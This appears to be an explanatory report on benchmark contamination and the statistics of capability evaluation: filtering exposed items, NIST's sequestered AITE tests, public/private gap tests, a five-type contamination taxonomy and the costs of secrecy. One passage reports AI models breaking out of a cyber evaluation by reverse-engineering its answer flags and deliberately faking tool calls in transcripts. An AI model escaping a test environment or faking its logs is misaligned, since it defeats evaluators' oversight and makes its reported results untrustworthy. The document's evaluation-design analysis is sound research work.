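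Suppose a test has 200 exposed questions and 200 unexposed ones. Half of the unexposed questions are easy and half are hard. The model correctly answers 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so its true accuracy is 40%. It correctly answers 90% of the exposed questions. Because easy questions look familiar, the filter keeps only 30 of the 100 easy unexposed questions but 70 of the 100 hard ones. It also keeps 11 exposed questions, which are 9.9% of the 111 it keeps and so within a 10% target.

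| Questions | Number | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 400 | 65% |
| Questions the filter keeps | 111 | 38% |
| The same, without the 11 exposed questions | 100 | 32% |

The filter removes most of the original 25-point error. The filtered score of 38% is close to the true 40%, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The leftover exposed questions raise the score by about 6 points, and the shortage of easy questions lowers it by 8.

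A filter that removed more of the exposed questions would make the estimate worse. If it removed all of them, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from the 100 remaining questions would contain 40% only about 64% of the time. With 400 remaining questions in the same proportions, the interval would contain 40% about 7% of the time. The estimate would understate the dangerous capability, as a score lowered by unlearning does.

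An evaluator can correct for difficulty by reweighting the survivors. In the example, restoring equal weight to the easy and hard groups gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. This works if the filter's choices within each group are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, and if exposure has not affected the measure of difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that using other models to measure difficulty assumes that those models are clean, which is the kind of assumption the audit is meant to check. Using human experts' results to measure difficulty would avoid this problem.

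Exposed items that remain after selection are harder to correct for. The earlier correction for an assumed contamination fraction requires an upper limit on that fraction, but false-discovery control limits only its average over repetitions. A method could meet a 10% target even if 20% of the selected items were exposed in half the repetitions, as long as none were exposed in the other half.

Selection also reduces precision. If half of the 322 virology questions were unexposed and the filter kept 44.7% of those, 72 would remain. At 40% accuracy, the margin of error would grow from about 5 points to 11.

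Conformal prediction intervals have a similar problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage on selected cases can be far below the stated level, even when it is correct on average over all cases. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe a drug-discovery dataset in which over 30% of the sets that predicted an active compound were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%.

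Their remedy is to calibrate only on cases that the same rule would have selected if they had been in the new case's place. These cases remain exchangeable with the new one after selection. For a benchmark, the evaluator would pass both the calibration questions and the new questions through the memorisation filter. If none of the questions that passed had been exposed, the interval would be valid for new questions that also pass the filter. In the example, 32% is the right answer for that population, which contains fewer easy questions than the population the benchmark was meant to represent.

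Dropping every exposed item may still not give the score of a model that never saw the test. Liu and colleagues count an item as exposed only if that exact item was in the training data, so a question whose paraphrase leaked counts as clean. Opoku and Banahene found that exposure can also help a model answer questions that never leaked. If that gain has spread to every item in the benchmark, no selection of those items can remove it.

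## NIST's blind test data: what keeping items secret does and does not restore

An evaluator who never releases the test items does not have to work out later which ones a model has seen. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, applies this idea by testing models on sequestered data, which NIST keeps from both model developers and the public (NIST, 2026).

### The first three tests

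Participation is voluntary. Some organisations provide an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well models perform it. Others submit models and learn how they compare. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

Testing began in August 2026. NIST plans four phases without fixed dates, starting with very few additional tests and models and eventually reaching hundreds of tests. In August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one system, Example Model 1, which *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model from autumn 2025. The table gives its scores and the score of a system that ignores the images. Lower scores are better.

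| Task | Items | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the probability that a measurement shows no quantum dot, one or two (mean squared error) | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 at most |
| Decide whether a list of DNA variants matches an image of sequencing data (average of two error rates) | 10,000 images | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Decide whether video frames show a public-safety event (weighted cost of errors) | 3,000 sets of three frames | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1.00 |

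A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that traps single electrons. On the quantum dot task and the DNA task, the model did worse than a system that always gives the same answer.

The public-safety interval may be far too narrow, a problem that keeping the test data secret does not prevent. In NIST's formula, the score is the share of events missed plus 1,980 times the false-alarm rate. With 3,000 trials, one false alarm would add at least 0.66, so a score of 0.069 means the model raised none, assuming NIST used the published weights. NIST calculates its intervals with the bootstrap, and resampling data that contain no false alarms never produces one. But a model with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also raise none in 3,000 trials about 5% of the time, and that rate would add about 2 to its expected score.

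None of the three tasks measures a dangerous capability. NIST assesses cyber, chemical and biological capabilities separately, through CAISI. But AITE's design would suit such tests, because NIST intends it partly for data that should not circulate publicly. A neutral organisation could test every model on the same virology questions while keeping the questions from developers and from people looking for hazardous information.

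### Testing the gap between public and withheld items

Keeping items secret does not change which population they represent. NIST chose its DNA images from difficult regions of the genome, so the interval applies only to those regions. To get an interval for a wider pool, the evaluator has to draw items at random from that pool.

Suppose an evaluator draws 400 virology questions at random from a large pool, publishes a random 300 and withholds the other 100. A model released later answers 180 of the public questions correctly (60%) and 46 of the withheld ones (46%). The withheld questions are a random sample that the model has not seen, so their 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, 36% to 56%, is valid for its accuracy on unseen questions from the pool. That interval includes values on both sides of a 50% threshold, so it doesn't show whether the model exceeds the threshold. The interval from the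 public questions, 54% to 66%, would place the model above it.

The evaluator can also test whether the 14-point gap is due to chance. If exposure had not helped, an average of 56.5 of the 226 correct answers would fall among the withheld questions. Under the batch calculation used for the Virology Capabilities Test, the probability that 46 or fewer would fall there is about 1%, so exposure is a likely explanation. The random split rules out a systematic difference in difficulty, whereas GSM1k relied on careful matching, which cannot rule one out.

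A small gap is weaker evidence that a model is clean. If exposure added 5 points to the public score, this test would detect it only about one time in five at the 5% level. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 1,200 public and 1,200 withheld questions. This comparison isn't possible with AITE, because all its items are secret.

### Gap tests on existing benchmarks

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru et al., 2026) randomly split 1,000 tool-use tasks into public and private halves and tested 20 models. The gaps between models' scores on the two halves ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. For a model that passes about 60% of the tasks, chance alone would keep the gap within about 6 points 95% of the time. Chance would produce a 9.6-point gap about 0.2% of the time for one model chosen in advance, and at most about 5% of the time for the largest gap among 20 models.

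But all 20 models attempted the same tasks, so if the public half were slightly easier, every gap would shift upwards. That could explain why the range lies mostly above zero. Bandi and colleagues warn against treating the gaps as evidence of memorisation.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) checked what memorisation would look like on a medical benchmark with 30% of its material public. They gave one model the public cases in its prompt and fine-tuned another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the evaluated models showed this pattern. The check makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, but it could miss a model that saw a few cases once and gained only a few points. Wu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between public and private scores, but it would be just as high if exposure had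 raised every model's public score by 10 points.

*GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, provides better evidence. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the public and private items were highly correlated and nearly equal. A gain shared by all the models on the public items could still go undetected if the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers, because those items would look easier.

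Very small tests provide little evidence. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 48 research-level mathematics problems, and OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of them with their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. By chance, three or four of the eight would be among those 20, so this result does not suggest that access helped. But with only eight solved problems, an advantage from access would have been statistically significant only if all eight had come from OpenAI's 28.

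### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination into five types by the remedy each requires. They argue that a private test set fixes only the first.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, even if reworded or translated | Training data include the test file | Withhold the items |
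| Derivative | The source of the item | A private genomics question comes from a published case report | Write items that require several sources |
| Temporal | An outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Training data include the later discovery | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ends |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items follow | A new word problem uses a familiar template | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, then compare scores |
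| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The model finds a solution online or in a leftover file | Isolate the test, review logs and monitor for breaches |

The first four are types of training-time contamination, while acquired contamination happens at run time. Derivative, temporal and distributional contamination can affect public and withheld items equally, so a gap test cannot detect them. Suppose a model scores 60% on both public and withheld questions about published cases, but only 40% on questions about unpublished cases. The gap between public and withheld questions is zero, and the interval around 60% is valid for the pool of published cases but wrong for unpublished ones.

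Whether that difference matters depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only if it lets a model score well without the claimed ability. A model that has memorized a dangerous protocol from a published paper can still give it to someone, so the 60% may be the right number for a test of hazardous knowledge, but it is too high for a test of solving new laboratory problems.

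Secrecy prevents one type of contamination and partly prevents another, search-time contamination, because an agent cannot look up a question and answer that are nowhere online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three things an agent may find: pages that identify the benchmark, the text a question came from, and the answer itself. Secrecy can prevent the first and usually the third, but the source text may still be public.

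Secrecy also fails when a model can derive the answers from public information. When OpenAI's models broke out of a cyber evaluation in July 2026, most of the agents had already worked out the correct flags by reverse-engineering the scheme that generates them. Angulo and colleagues report that this scheme could be recovered from the benchmark's published code. They recommend publishing the procedure that generates a test's items so that others can make fresh ones, but the incident suggests keeping any part that reveals the answers private.

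The investigators also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they examined contained deliberately faked tool calls, so a review of the model's logs may miss a breach. Angulo and colleagues recommend also monitoring the network from outside the test environment.

### An audit of 41 documents

Angulo and colleagues tested whether other people could apply the classification by having two outside coders read 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluation reports. For the first capability score in each document, the coders recorded how fully the document reported eight things, including controls for each type of contamination.

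Their agreement was low. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight variables, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded five documents a second time, the two sets of codes agreed at 0.84.

The low agreement is partly due to how kappa works. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination in 79% of documents, but almost every code was "absent", so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa was zero. They disagreed more substantially about acquired contamination, where they matched on only 55% of documents. Of those 18 disagreements, 10 were about whether that type could apply at all. A developer and an outside reader could therefore reach different conclusions about the same evaluation.

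One of the study's authors settled the disputed codes. Of the 38 documents left after exclusions, 5% fully reported controls for direct contamination, none did for derivative contamination, and 8% did for each of temporal and distributional contamination. Acquired contamination could apply to 21 documents, and one of them (5%) fully reported controls for it. That figure could have been anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how the disputes were resolved.

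No document covered all five types. The exact percentages are uncertain, but most of these documents clearly report little about contamination. But the audit included only one score per document, so it does not show that a system card lacks controls for its biology or hacking tests.

Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators attach a short form to each published score, marking each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. Someone testing a closed model could honestly write "unknown" for direct contamination of a public test. The entry for acquired contamination has to describe the particular run.

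### Rewriting questions that have leaked

Rewriting public questions would take less work than keeping a secret set. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways to rewrite questions, using ten models and five benchmarks. They took models that had passed three contamination checks and fine-tuned them on the original questions.

The study compared results question by question on two measures. Fidelity is how closely a clean model's results on the new version of the benchmark match its results on the original. Contamination resistance is how closely a contaminated model's results on the new version match the clean model's. Overall accuracy can hide a failure on either measure, because a model might get 50 of 100 questions right both before and after rewriting, but a completely different 50.

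No method that kept the meaning of the questions significantly improved resistance to contamination on all five benchmarks, compared with leaving the questions unchanged. Methods that changed the meaning resisted contamination better but lost fidelity. This fits the leak experiment by Opoku and Banahene, in which most of the gain from exposure carried over to paraphrases.

The loss of fidelity matters less to an evaluator who needs only an average. An interval for generalized accuracy requires that the new questions represent the same population and are equally hard on average, but the model need not succeed on the same questions as before. Rewriting the questions does not guarantee either condition, so the evaluator would have to test the new ones on people or on models known to be uncontaminated.

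### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders cannot look for mistakes in a secret answer key, so users of AITE have to trust the checks that NIST organised. NIST had four experts inspect every labelled quantum-dot diagram, but an expert only spot-checked the DNA data. Publishing old items after replacing them would let others find errors, though too late to correct decisions that relied on those items.

Outsiders also have to trust the arrangements for access. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI can see many of the problems and solutions under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI also regrets not insisting on being free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems about this arrangement. Comparing scores on the shared and withheld problems could help reveal a breach of the agreement, but only Epoch AI can run that comparison.

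*LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) objects that private tests make independent verification harder. It proposes publishing each question as the internal values a model computes while reading it. Another model could answer from a translated version of those values, but developers could not train on the unpublished text. This works only if the values can be translated reliably between models and nobody can reconstruct the questions. Tests in which an agent takes many steps would also need a different format, so the proposal does not yet suit most hacking evaluations.

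Each use of a secret test can reveal something about it. To test a closed model that runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. Running the model on the evaluator's own machines avoids this exposure, but developers may not want to hand over their most valuable models.

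Scores alone can reveal information too. With 100 withheld questions, the standard error is about 5 points. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions with independent errors and reports the best result, that score will be about 9 points too high on average. Giving each version a 99.75% interval restores 95% coverage for all 20 together and makes the margins about 50% wider. This correction guarantees coverage only if the developer fixes all 20 versions before seeing any scores. If the developer uses each score to choose the next version, the evaluator should limit the number of submissions or use new questions.

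New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, as in live hacking competitions. If they are 5 points harder, a model that has improved by 5 points will get the same score as before, and a developer might wrongly conclude that its dangerous capability has not grown. An evaluator can reduce this risk by writing several years' worth of questions at the start and dividing them at random into batches. The batches would then be equally hard on average, but the later ones would need years of secure storage, and papers published in the meantime could answer some of their questions.
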